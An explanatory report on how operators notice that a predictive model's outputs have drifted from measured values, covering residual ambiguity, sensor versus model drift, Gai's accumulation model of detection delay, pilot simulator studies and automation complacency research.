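# How operators notice that an AI model's predictions have drifted from measured values

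## What is silent degradation, and what can a gap between prediction and measurement mean?

Chemical plants, power stations, aircraft and hospitals use computer models to estimate quantities that people can also measure, such as the temperature in a reactor or the level of a drug in a patient's blood. The model may be a set of physical equations, a statistical fit to old records or a neural network. Its *prediction* (its estimate of the quantity) often appears on a screen beside the measured value, and an *operator* (a pilot, control-room operator or clinician) watches both and acts on them.

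A model that was accurate when engineers installed it can lose accuracy later, as equipment wears, raw materials change or a hospital begins to admit different patients. This loss is called *silent degradation* if it triggers no alarm, error message or visible change of status. The prediction continues to update and look plausible. The only sign may be that the predicted and measured values, which used to agree, have begun to differ, and it is often unclear which of them is wrong.

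### One reactor, two temperatures

In a chemical reactor, for example, a thermometer in the outlet pipe measures the temperature, and a model computes the same temperature from the feed rate, the feed composition, the inlet temperature and the coolant flow. The screen shows both temperatures as numbers and as lines on a trend chart. The *gap*, which the technical literature calls the residual, is the prediction minus the measured value. If the model predicts 353 °C and the thermometer reads 350 °C, the gap is +3 °C.

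Even when everything is working, the gap between prediction and measurement varies from reading to reading. In this reactor, this noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C, so about 95% of the gaps are within 2 °C of zero. If the prediction drifts upwards by 0.1 °C a day while the reactor and thermometer stay the same, the error takes ten days to reach one standard deviation of the noise and a month to reach 3 °C. There is no sudden change to notice, and the temperature alarms don't go off because the reactor's actual temperature is normal.

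*Model drift* is a gradual worsening of a model's predictions because the world, the inputs or the model itself has changed since engineers built it. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) review how clinical models decay in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. In one of their examples, developers train a model on elderly patients and a hospital then uses it on younger ones. In another, a new clinical guideline changes the label for the same patient data. They call slow decline a soft failure, in contrast to a hard failure, which a single corrupt input can cause. They warn that soft failure "may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring".

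The thermometer can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Sensor drift* is a gradual error in the measured value while the real quantity is unchanged. Nuclear plants have traditionally calibrated their process instruments by hand at each refuelling outage, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006) notes that a faulty sensor can keep running until the next calibration. The review cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the manually calibrated instruments needed correction. An operator who trusts the sensor will therefore usually be right, at least in a plant that calibrates on schedule, but will have little practice with sensors that are wrong.

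The word "drift" alone doesn't distinguish a sensor problem from a model problem. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of virtual copies that run alongside a physical system, lists ageing equipment, degraded sensors and new operating regimes together as causes of drift. Grouping them is reasonable for detecting that something has changed, but less helpful to someone who must decide whether to call the instrument technician or the modelling team.

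### Four causes of the same 3 °C

A little algebra shows why the gap is ambiguous. Let *E* be the outlet temperature the reactor would have if it still behaved as it did when engineers built the model. The prediction is *E* + *m*, where *m* is the model's error. The measured value is *E* + *d* + *b* + *n*, where *d* is a real change in the process, *b* is the sensor's error and *n* is noise. Subtract one from the other and *E* drops out:

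gap = *m* − *d* − *b* − *n*

A gap of +3 °C can come from *m* = 3, *d* = −3, *b* = −3, *n* = −3 or some mixture of these. The screen looks the same in each case, but the right response depends on the cause.

| Cause of the +3 °C gap | True outlet temperature | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model drift | 350 °C, as it should be | Leave the reactor alone, stop relying on the prediction, ask for a correction to the model |
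| Sensor drift | 353 °C, as it should be | Treat the reactor as 3 °C hotter than the reading, ask for a calibration |
| Process change | 350 °C, where a healthy reactor would give 353 °C | Find out why the reactor runs cool (a tired catalyst, a different feed) and deal with it |
| Noise | Unclear from one reading | Wait for more readings |

Suppose the operator wrongly decides that the reactor has cooled and raises its temperature by 3 °C. If the thermometer was at fault, the true temperature is now 356 °C. If the model was at fault, a healthy reactor now runs 3 °C too hot. The opposite mistake, blaming the model for a real process change, may be worse because adjusting the model closes the gap and leaves no sign of the fault still in the reactor.

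Process change and model drift also overlap. A catalyst that slowly loses activity changes the process and makes the model out of date. If the engineers intend to replace the catalyst, the gap between predicted and measured temperature reflects a process change, and the model still describes the process they want. If they intend to keep running with the older catalyst, the model has drifted and needs an update.

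Noise alone can produce a 3 °C gap. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, a gap at least that large will occur about once in 370 readings, or about four times a day on a screen that refreshes every minute with independent readings. The significance of a gap also depends on how uncertain the two values are. *Quantifying and combining uncertainty for improving the behavior of Digital Twin Systems* (Deantoni, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation of a small heated incubator. It counts the measured and simulated temperatures as consistent if the bands of two standard deviations around each overlap. The averaged sensor reading had a standard deviation of about 0.2 °C throughout, while the simulation's standard deviation grew to 2.52 °C after 2,500 seconds. A 3 °C gap would therefore clearly fail the test at the start of a run but pass it at the end.

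A gap can also appear when data is corrupted between the instrument and the screen. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) tested detection software on simulated sensor signals with sudden and gradual faults. Corrupted data was easy to identify because it leaves odd marks such as exact repeats, zeros and isolated spikes, and the software named the cause correctly in at least 99% of the cases it detected.

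Slow sensor drift was harder to identify. Klymenko proved that if a sensor's error grows no faster than the process itself could plausibly move, the readings have exactly the same statistics as a real trend in the process, so no test on that one signal can tell the two apart better than by chance. Of the 207 sensor drifts the software detected, it attributed 2 to the instrument and 176 to process changes. When Klymenko added a second signal that measured the rate of change directly, the software attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts to the instrument. No people took part, and the software compared each reading with a simple forecast from the signal's own past, whereas an AI model would draw on other instruments. But the proof does not depend on who or what examines the signal, and the algebra of the gap between prediction and measurement has the same form, so an operator who sees only the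 gap faces the same limit.

What helps is evidence from outside the gap, and there are several places to find it:

- **The maintenance log.** *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) describes a hypothetical model whose errors rise gradually after a technician replaces a sensor. Recalibration shows that the new sensor reads with a constant offset, and once someone corrects the offset the errors return to normal with the model untouched.
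- **Like-for-like comparison.** A sensor or model may simply be less accurate in some conditions than in others. *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?* (2024), which deals with gas sensors, separates this from true drift by evaluating the error under the same environmental conditions at different times. In the reactor, that would mean comparing today's gap with last month's at the same feed rate.
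- **The shape of the gap.** Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, distinguish a fixed offset from a proportional error, a hidden change in load, a change in how fast the process responds and a change in the relation between the model's internal state and its output. A fixed offset gives the same gap at every temperature, whereas a proportional error gives a larger gap at higher temperatures.
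- **A second model.** In a refinery case in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021), several newly designed models drifted away from the measurements when operating conditions changed, while an existing reference model went on matching them. That pattern points at the new models and clears the measurement.

### When the measurement arrives

The reactor's thermometer reading is available immediately, so the operator can compare it with the model's prediction at any time. Two other common arrangements make this comparison harder.

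Measurements often arrive late. Industry uses many models because the quantity of interest is hard to measure continuously. A *soft sensor* is a model that estimates such a quantity from others that are easy to measure, for instance the purity of a product from temperatures and flows. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) reports that plants typically sample the real quantity once per eight-hour shift or once a day. Laboratory analysis then adds a delay of hours or even days, according to *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), which stresses that the result should be compared with the prediction for the time of sampling. If a technician draws a sample at 08:00 and the result comes back at 14:00, it should be compared with the 08:00 prediction. A gap between the result and the 14:00 prediction may only reflect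 changes in the process since 08:00.

Medicine has the same problem over longer periods, since a prediction about a patient can't be checked until the outcome is known. Until then, as Guan and colleagues explain, a hospital can check whether the spread of the model's outputs has changed, but not whether those outputs are right.

Plants also use late results for a routine correction, the *bias update*, which shifts a model's output towards the latest measurement. Siang and colleagues describe the usual sequence in a plant. The operator flips a switch when someone takes the sample, then decides whether to believe the result when it comes back. If the operator accepts it, the control system computes the gap, smooths it so that the correction does not suddenly disturb the controller, and subtracts it from later predictions. Bias updates take little effort, and according to the refinery study,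 one would probably have been enough for its drifting models. Full retraining takes longer. Zong and colleagues note that new sampling, laboratory work and retraining can take hours or days, during which biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

In the remaining arrangement, the measured value is an input to the model, so the two numbers on the screen are not independent. Deantoni and colleagues average the simulated and measured temperatures, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. When both are equally uncertain, the average falls halfway between them, so a display that showed it as the prediction would make a real 3 °C disagreement appear as 1.5 °C. They warn that averaging can hide a real change, such as an open incubator lid, and that the result could be a fire. They therefore check that the two values are consistent before averaging them. In a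 simulated run with a sudden loss of insulation, the check detected the fault within a few control cycles and the system switched off the heater. A slow drift would be harder to catch, because the two uncertainty bands would overlap for much longer.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a model's predictions have drifted, an operator who reports the drift has a *hit*, and one who doesn't has a *miss*. When they haven't drifted, reporting drift is a *false alarm*, and reporting nothing is correct.

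Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but misses more drift. Suppose the reactor's operator reacts to any single reading with a gap larger than 2 °C. Before any drift begins, about one reading in 22 will cause a false alarm. On the tenth day of drift, when the true error is 1 °C, about one reading in six will exceed the limit. Raising the limit to 3 °C cuts false alarms to one reading in 370, but on the tenth day only one reading in 44 will exceed it.

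Software faces the same trade-off between speed and false alarms. On recordings from a water-circulation rig, Klymenko's detectors found 32 of 33 disturbances with a median delay of 15 seconds and 46 false alarms an hour. A simpler rule, which flags readings far from the recent average, found all 33 with only 11 false alarms an hour, but took 35 seconds. Most of the faults that such software misses develop slowly. In the simulated signals, this was true of 55 of the 61 faults that set off no detector.

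The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a fault until the operator reports or acts on it. Some delay is unavoidable for a gradual fault, because there is almost nothing to detect at first. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) shows how much the delay can vary. The study simulated a drift of 2.5 °C in one temperature sensor of an air-conditioning system over two days. A standard statistical method signalled the fault continuously only from the 900th of 1,032 samples, while a modified version did so from the 220th. Both methods were automatic and used a fixed alarm threshold, which a person glancing at a screen does not have.

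### Look, see, attribute, act

To correct a drift, the operator has to look at the predicted and measured values, see that the gap is larger than noise would explain, attribute it to the right cause, and act. A failure at any of these four steps can look the same from the outside, because no action follows.

Operators can miss drift by checking too seldom. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants; Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define it more briefly as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". It need not be due to laziness. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

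Whether an operator sees a gap depends on how large it is relative to the noise and on how the screen displays it. An experiment that asks people to watch two lines and press a button when they separate measures only this step. The participants are already watching and don't have to explain or repair anything, so they probably notice the gap sooner than a busy operator would.

*Automation bias* can affect how operators explain a gap between prediction and measurement. It is the habit of giving an automated output more weight than the other visible evidence justifies, either by following it when it is wrong or by not acting when it gives no alert. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. A drifting model can produce both kinds of advice failure at once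 by displaying a wrong number without raising an alarm. Lawrence and colleagues report that when a soft sensor performs badly, engineers check the input data for failed sensors and transmission faults before they retrain the model, which guards against one kind of error in explaining the gap.

Acting on a gap may require authority or time that the operator does not have, such as permission to take a sensor out of service. In a plant with bias updates, it can be as simple as flipping a switch. An operator who accepts a laboratory result has in effect decided that the model is wrong. Siang and colleagues include slow drift in laboratory instruments among the reasons soft sensors fail. If such drift caused the gap, accepting the result copies the laboratory's error into the prediction, and the two values on the screen agree again.

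## How quickly can a person see the gap opening?

A person watching a noisy signal for a change will notice a sudden shift of one standard deviation in roughly ten seconds. They will notice a drift that builds up over some seconds by the time it reaches one to three standard deviations. Gai (1975) measured these delays in a doctoral thesis, *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*. The thesis, which also contains a mathematical model of the observer, deals only with seeing the change.

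### A running total of surprises

Gai's observers watched a horizontal bar move up and down around a marked centre line. In normal operation the movement was random and the bar's average position was the centre line. A fault shifted that average up or down. The bar's position corresponds to the gap between the predicted and measured temperatures in the reactor.

In the model, the observer has an expectation of where the bar will be, and corrects it after each reading. Gai used a Kalman filter for this, a standard method of estimating a quantity from noisy readings. In its simplest form the correction is:

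new expectation = old expectation + *K* × (reading − old expectation)

The number *K*, called the gain, lies between 0 and 1. If single readings are unreliable, the best gain is small, so the expectation moves slowly. Gai's full version also includes how the bar normally moves, in particular its tendency to return to the centre.

The term in brackets, which we can call *surprise*, is the difference between what the observer saw and what they expected. Surprises scatter evenly around zero while everything works, but tend to fall on one side of it after a fault.

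Gai first tried the simplest rule, in which the observer reports a fault as soon as one surprise is large enough. But the surprises at the moments when his observers pressed the button, after he had subtracted their reaction time, had nothing special about them. He concluded that people accumulate evidence, and gave the observer a running total:

new total = old total + surprise − allowance (or zero, if the result is negative)

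The observer reports a fault when the total reaches a threshold. The table shows an invented example for the reactor, with an allowance of 0.2 °C and a threshold of 4 °C.

| Reading | Surprise (°C) | Surprise minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 (reset) |
| 3 | +0.9 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | +1.4 | +1.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | +0.2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | +1.1 | +0.9 | 2.8 |
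| 7 | +1.6 | +1.4 | 4.2 (report) |

No single surprise is larger than 2 °C, so an operator who reacts only to single readings beyond that limit would have reported nothing.

The allowance stops small chance deviations from adding up. Gai set it at half the smallest shift that the observer is looking for. Without the reset at zero, a long healthy period would leave the total far below zero, and a new fault would have to cancel that deficit before it could count. Because a fault can cause upward or downward changes, the model keeps a separate total for each. Automatic cumulative-sum alarms do the same arithmetic in software.

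The threshold depends on how many false alarms and misses the observer will accept. Gai set both rates at 5% because his observers had pressed the button too early in 8 of about 150 trials.

### Two laws for the delay

The model gives a simple prediction for each kind of fault if the allowance is small enough to ignore.

Suppose the average suddenly shifts by an amount *C*. The expectation moves part of the way towards the new readings, so only a fraction *α* of the shift remains as surprise. The noise averages out over time, and after *t* seconds the total is about *αCt*. It reaches the threshold *h* when *αCt* = *h*, which means that

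size × delay = *h*/*α*, a constant.

A shift half as large takes twice as long to notice.

Now suppose the average drifts steadily with slope *s*. After *t* seconds it has moved by *st*, and the surprise is about *αst*. The total is the area under that rising line, *αst*²/2. Setting this equal to *h* gives

slope × delay² = 2*h*/*α*, also a constant.

Halving the slope therefore multiplies the delay by the square root of two, or about 1.4. For an observer who waited until the bar reached a fixed distance from the centre, halving the slope would double the delay. The experiment can therefore distinguish between the two kinds of observer.

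### What two observers did

Two graduate students from Gai's laboratory, A.C. and B.C., took part. Each session had 160 trials. Every trial began normally, and a fault started about four seconds later. The students knew that every trial would have a fault and that it could be any of four sizes, up or down. They pressed one button for up and another for down, had one attempt per trial, and had nothing else to do. The bar was easier to read than two numbers on a screen, because its distance from the centre line showed the gap directly.

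In the first session, the average shifted to a new value within one second and stayed there. The table gives the mean delays, with shift sizes in standard deviations of the bar's normal movement.

| Size of shift (SD) | A.C.: delay (s) | A.C.: size × delay | B.C.: delay (s) | B.C.: size × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 | 20.9 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| about 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| about 2 | 5.15 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
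| about 3 | 4.17 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 9.3 |

The size of the shift varied sixfold, but the product stayed within about 25% for each observer. Single trials were much less regular. For the smallest shift, A.C.'s delays averaged 20.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

Another session used steady drifts:

| Slope (SD per second) | A.C.: delay (s) | A.C.: slope × delay² | B.C.: delay (s) | B.C.: slope × delay² |
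|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1/12 | 12.3 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| about 1/6 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 16.2 |
| about 1/3 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| about 1/2 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 5.7 | 16.2 |

Both observers took 2.3 times as long to notice the slowest drift as the fastest, which was six times steeper. The square law predicts a ratio of 2.4, and a fixed-distance rule predicts 6. A.C. reported the slowest drift when it had moved the average by about one standard deviation, and the fastest when it had moved the average by 2.7. Accumulation should produce this pattern, because a slow drift gives the observer more time to collect evidence while the drift is still small.

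Gai found no statistically significant difference in the products between fault sizes, but with 32 trials per size and two observers, the test could have missed a moderate departure from the laws. The threshold also seems less fixed than the model assumes. It should be the same for shifts and drifts, and for B.C. the accumulated area at the moment of reporting was about 8 in both sessions, but for A.C. it was about 11 for shifts and 7 for drifts. Gai chose the model's settings by trial and error, which makes a good fit less impressive.

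A third session shows that observers need less evidence to report a fault when they know one must be there. Each trial now lasted exactly ten seconds, and the students knew it. A.C.'s mean delay for the smallest shift fell from 20.9 to 4.4 seconds, and B.C.'s from 17.0 to 4.8. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because at most 6.5 seconds remained once the fault had begun. But delays for the largest shift fell too, from 4.2 to 2.6 seconds for A.C., and the product of shift size and delay was no longer constant. To reproduce the results, Gai had to allow more false alarms in the model as the ten seconds ran out.

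For a control-room operator, by contrast, nothing is wrong on most days. Under the model, this alone should not slow detection very much. The model adapts a test by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the threshold rises only logarithmically as the accepted false-alarm rate falls. By Wald's formula, an observer who accepts false alarms a hundred times less often than Gai's students needs a threshold about 2.6 times as high, which would make the delay 1.6 times as long for a steady drift.

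### Several instruments at once

Gai next tried the model on a harder task, in a Boeing 707 simulator that flew automatic landings. Two new observers watched the instruments and pressed a button when the airspeed or glide-slope indicator went wrong. The glide-slope indicator shows whether the aircraft is above or below its proper descent path. Nine landings in ten contained a fault.

Gai accounted for divided attention by assuming that an instrument becomes noisier to the observer the less they look at it. In his example, the pilot looks at the airspeed indicator 10% of the time, so its noise is ten times what it would be if the pilot watched it constantly.

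When the faults appeared almost instantly, mean delays ranged from 6 to 25 seconds for airspeed and from 5 to 16 seconds for the glide slope. In a second set of landings, the faults grew gradually, reaching about two thirds of their full size after 20 seconds. Airspeed delays rose to between 20 and 62 seconds. One observer's glide-slope delays did not rise, even though the glide-slope faults were half as large as before. The two sets also differed in their background disturbances, which were slower in the second. Gai had to change one of the model's settings to match the new results.

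*An experimental analysis of human monitoring behavior in multivariable failure detection tasks*, a report from Delft University of Technology, is closer to the reactor operator's situation because every fault was a steady drift. Observers watched one or more randomly moving signals and had to detect and classify each drift. The experimenters varied the number of displays, the size of the drift, the speed of the signals and whether the displays moved together. They also varied whether one signal or several drifted, and whether the observer knew this beforehand. The results agreed well overall with a model that, like Gai's, combined an estimator with an accumulating decision rule. The experimenters concluded that the detection strategy stayed constant, based on how far the signals had moved when people responded. The study extends support for the accumulation model beyond Gai's few observers,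 but its observers were also there to look for faults.

Engineers have continued to use the idea. *Application of Kalman filtering to pilot detection of failures* (2001) bases a model of the pilot on an extended Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear systems, and demonstrates it on faults in a simulated Boeing 737. The demonstration shows what faults the model can detect but adds no new evidence on how quickly people detect them.

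### Slow and sudden faults in the cockpit

In simulator studies of autopilot faults, pilots have real work to do, but no model prediction appears on the screen. The pilot's knowledge of what the aircraft should be doing takes the place of the prediction, and the instruments provide the measurement.

In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (1968), Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues had 18 airline pilots fly 702 simulated landing approaches in a Boeing 707-720B. In some approaches, the autopilot slowly pushed the aircraft off course, by 0.25 degrees per second. In others, it stopped controlling one axis. The instruments kept showing the aircraft's true position and attitude. Some approaches had a caution light or a panel that identified the fault, and others had only the warning flags built into the instruments.

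The dead autopilot was harder to notice than the drifting one. The pilots missed 39 of 216 dead failures but only 5 of 216 drifts, according to *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of failure-detection research. Without a caution light, their mean delays were 15.7 seconds for dead failures and 7.2 seconds for drifts. A drift produces a growing deviation, whereas an autopilot that has stopped working may leave the aircraft on course until wind or a needed manoeuvre reveals the fault. A prediction frozen at a plausible value would be similarly hard to notice in a steady plant. However, Vreuls and colleagues warn that the pilots must have realised very early that something would fail on every approach, so they were on their guard.

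The pilots in *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) had less reason to expect trouble, because the researchers told them the study was about using autopilots in routine flying. Four faults then occurred during a flight of about 70 minutes in a simulated Piper Malibu, a single-engine aircraft. The first study had 29 pilots and the second had 24. Some pilots in the second had also flown in the first, so they may have guessed what was coming.

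Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, told 20 airline pilots that they were judging the realism of a simulator and asked them to call out anything unusual. In one scenario, an engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In another, ice built up and slowly pushed the nose up. The table compares the delays across these studies, using the autopilot flights from van den Eijkel and colleagues.

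| Fault | Valid reading on view? | Mean delay (s) | Delay measured up to | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot drifts, 0.25°/s | Yes | 7.2 | Response | Vreuls and colleagues |
| Autopilot goes dead | Yes | 15.7 | Response | Vreuls and colleagues |
| Uncommanded roll, 12–15°/s | Yes | 3.2 | First response | Beringer and Harris |
| Uncommanded roll, 6°/s | Yes | 5.9* | Autopilot off | Beringer and Harris |
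| Uncommanded roll, 1°/s | Yes | 11.7* | Autopilot off | Beringer and Harris |
| Nose drifts up, 0.2°/s | Yes | 17.7* | Autopilot off | Beringer and Harris |
| Attitude indicator drifts | No, but a faint horizon outside | 48.8 | First diagnosis | Beringer and Harris |
| Engine fades | Yes | 20.4 | Spoken report | van den Eijkel and colleagues |
| Ice builds up | No obvious one | 77.7 | Spoken report | van den Eijkel and colleagues |

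*Only pilots who switched the autopilot off as their first action.

Slower faults took longer to notice, as the square law predicts. Beringer and Harris's pilots took twice as long to respond to a roll that was six times slower, while the law predicts 2.4 times as long. The two rolls happened in different phases of flight, and both response times include reaching for the switch, so an exact match would be surprising.

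Some pilots took much longer than average. Many first tried to fly against the faulty autopilot by hand, and in the slow pitch drift they took 46 seconds on average to switch it off. Three never diagnosed that fault and flew the aircraft manually with the autopilot still engaged. In the second study, pilots first responded to a slow pitch drift between 0.3 and 74 seconds after the fault began.

Of these cases, the drifting attitude indicator most resembles sensor drift in the reactor. The instrument gradually began to show a false right bank, and the autopilot banked the aircraft left in response. The pilots first levelled the wings after 22 seconds on average, helped by the horizon outside, and many did so before they knew which reading was wrong. On average, they took 49 seconds to recognise the general problem and 59 seconds to identify the instrument, and the slowest took more than four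 minutes.

Automatic compensation can also hide a fault while it grows. In one of Beringer and Harris's scenarios, the trim, which sets the aircraft's resting pitch, ran steadily towards nose-down. The autopilot held the nose up until it reached the limit of its force. By then the trim was far from its correct setting, and 13 of 24 pilots went on to fly too fast or come close to hitting the ground. Half the pilots had an alarm tone, but it made no apparent difference.

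A person can also compensate for a problem without noticing it. Two of van den Eijkel and colleagues' pilots, flying by hand, noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall. The researchers think these pilots had been correcting for the ice subconsciously. With the autopilot on, pilots did not notice the icing until the stall in eight of the 20 flights. Flying by hand shortened the mean delay in noticing icing by eight seconds, a borderline statistically significant difference, but made no difference for the engine problem.

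Older research is divided on whether controlling a system helps a person notice its faults. Gawron describes a 1977 experiment in which 15 professional pilots missed faults only on the axis they were flying themselves. In simpler tracking tasks, people who controlled the system noticed faults sooner than people who watched. One explanation is that control helps when the workload is light and the operator's own corrections reveal the fault. A reactor operator who keeps having to adjust the coolant might notice a real change in the process. But if the model's prediction is wrong while the reactor is working normally, the operator won't feel any difference unless the operator or the control system acts on the prediction.

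### From seconds to weeks

Gai's slowest drift took 12 seconds to move the average by one standard deviation. The drift in the reactor takes ten days, 72,000 times as long. The data don't show that the square law holds over that range.

A rough calculation shows what the law would mean if it did. The position of Gai's bar was almost unrelated to where it had been one second earlier, so one second of watching can count as one independent reading. For A.C., slope times delay squared was then about 14. For the reactor's drift of 0.1 °C a day, the predicted delay depends on how often the operator compares the two temperatures:

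| The operator compares | Predicted delay | Size of the drift by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 7.5 hours | 0.03 °C |
| Every hour | 2.4 days | 0.24 °C |
| Every eight hours | 7 days | 0.7 °C |
| Every day | 12 days | 1.2 °C |

These delays are best read as lower limits. The first row is implausible for a person, who would have to add up 450 readings correctly to find a drift of 0.03 °C on a screen that shows whole degrees. The last row is more plausible, but it still assumes that the operator works every day and remembers twelve days of gaps as well as A.C. remembered the last few seconds. In a real control room, operators would have to pass on the running total at each change of shift.

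The allowance, which hardly matters in the short experiments, also becomes important here because the total can't start to grow until the drift is larger than the allowance. Gai typically used an allowance of an eighth of a standard deviation, which the reactor's drift would need 30 hours to reach. For very slow drifts, this wait makes up most of the delay and doubles whenever the slope is halved, so the delay is closer to the fixed-distance rule than to the square law.

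A more serious problem is that the expectation adapts. In the simplest Kalman filter, it moves towards every new reading and nothing pulls it back. When the readings drift steadily, the expectation follows a fixed distance behind. The surprise levels off at *s*/*K*, the slope divided by the gain, however far the readings drift.

Suppose the reactor's operator has no firm idea of what the gap should be and judges it by what has been usual lately. Each day, the operator's sense of the usual gap moves 20% of the way towards the current gap. The surprise is the difference between the two. With a drift of 0.1 °C a day, it levels off at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 °C, even though the prediction is wrong by 3 °C after a month. If the operator's allowance is 0.5 °C or more, the average surprise adds nothing to the running total, and only random variation can lead to a report. A sudden jump of 3 °C would be much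 easier to notice because the surprise on the first day would be the full 3 °C.

The outcome is different if the observer believes in a fixed normal value. In Gai's equations the bar always tends to return to the centre, so the observer's expectation never fully adjusts to a fault. In a one-variable version, the fraction of a lasting shift that remains as surprise is *r*/(*r* + *K*), where *r* is the rate at which the observer expects the bar to return. Half the shift remains if *r* and *K* are equal, and none remains if *r* is zero. Gai's students had good reason to keep believing in a fixed normal value, because they had a centre line on the screen and had watched the normal motion until they said they knew it.

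In principle, the reactor's operator also has a fixed reference, because the gap should average zero. But if the model has always predicted a degree or two high at some feed rates, the operator ends up comparing the gap with its usual size, which can change. An operator returning from three weeks' leave might then notice a drift that colleagues on shift had got used to, although Gai's experiments did not test this.

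These calculations all assume that someone is watching. Gai's two observers had lost enthusiasm by the end of the first set of simulated landings because all they did was monitor, and he paid them four dollars an hour for the second set. He recommended that later experiments run over a longer period, with only a few landings a day and a low failure rate, to approximate pilots' real situation.

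## Why do operators stop comparing the two values?

Operators stop comparing the two values mainly because they almost always find no discrepancy and have other work to do. In laboratory experiments, checking declines within half an hour, but mainly when people have several tasks to do at once. Some of this decline is sensible, and researchers disagree about how much of it counts as complacency.

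### Three tasks and a green light

The best-known evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a PC. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 people.

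Participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. Software did most of the gauge monitoring for them.

Each gauge's pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one pointer shifted away from the middle. If the software detected the shift, a red light came on and the pointer returned to the middle within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to press the right key. After that the computer corrected the fault anyway, so anyone who had missed it saw four normal gauges again.

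These faults were silent, and the gauges showed the true state throughout. But the pointer shifted to a new position instead of drifting steadily, and the screen showed no prediction. Participants only had to compare the pointer with the middle of its scale.

For one group, the software always caught the same share of the faults, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch any faults it missed. The researchers expected the constant group to do worse because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that a first impression of a device hardens if every later encounter is the same.

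In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In each of the eleven later blocks, the group with variable software caught significantly more of the faults the software missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The 1993 article reports that the groups diverged at about 20 minutes. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the experiment. The constant group then improved but never matched the other group.

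Gawron reports detection rates from a related study with the same kinds of task. People who monitored the engine by hand caught 70% of its malfunctions. With automated monitoring, they caught fewer than 40%. Pilots did better, but caught fewer than 60%.

A person who checks software poorly can still catch more faults with it than a person working alone, as long as the software works well. Suppose the software catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches 40% of the other two. Together they catch about 15, whereas a person monitoring by hand with a 70% detection rate would catch about 11. If the software stops working and the person's rate stays at 40%, the person catches only about 6.

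Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. The decline in monitoring therefore seems to occur only when people have other tasks. Yet in the 1992 report, the group that watched the gauges better was no worse at tracking or managing fuel. The group whose software had constant reliability could apparently have watched more closely without doing measurably worse on its other tasks, so its poorer monitoring looks more like a habit than a shortage of attention.

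The effect of the level of reliability is less clear. In the 1992 report, people whose software caught 14 of 16 faults did not differ significantly from people whose software caught 9. But the study had 24 people spread over four schedules, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference. In another experiment that Gawron describes, people caught fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley list workload, reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring.

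Even the better software in these experiments failed twice every ten minutes. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a rarer failure, which happened only once, either early or late in the session. People who had several tasks were more likely to miss it when it came late. A single late failure is closer to what operators face with a model that has worked well for a long time, although a session was still only a small part of a working day.

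In a separate, small experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally performed it slightly badly. In the tracking task, these lapses made the target drift slowly away from the centre. The researchers asked participants to note the lapses and report them afterwards. Those with automated tracking reported half the drifts, and those with automated fuel management reported a quarter of the lapses in that task. Only six people had each kind of automation, and they may have forgotten some of what they saw. Still, the drifts were in plain view and participants had been told to look for them.

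### Where attention goes

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains the decline in checking as a change in how people divide their attention. When the automation performs well, operators have little reason to check it, and other tasks compete for their attention. Because failures are rare, skipping a check almost never has a bad consequence, so operators skip the next one more readily.

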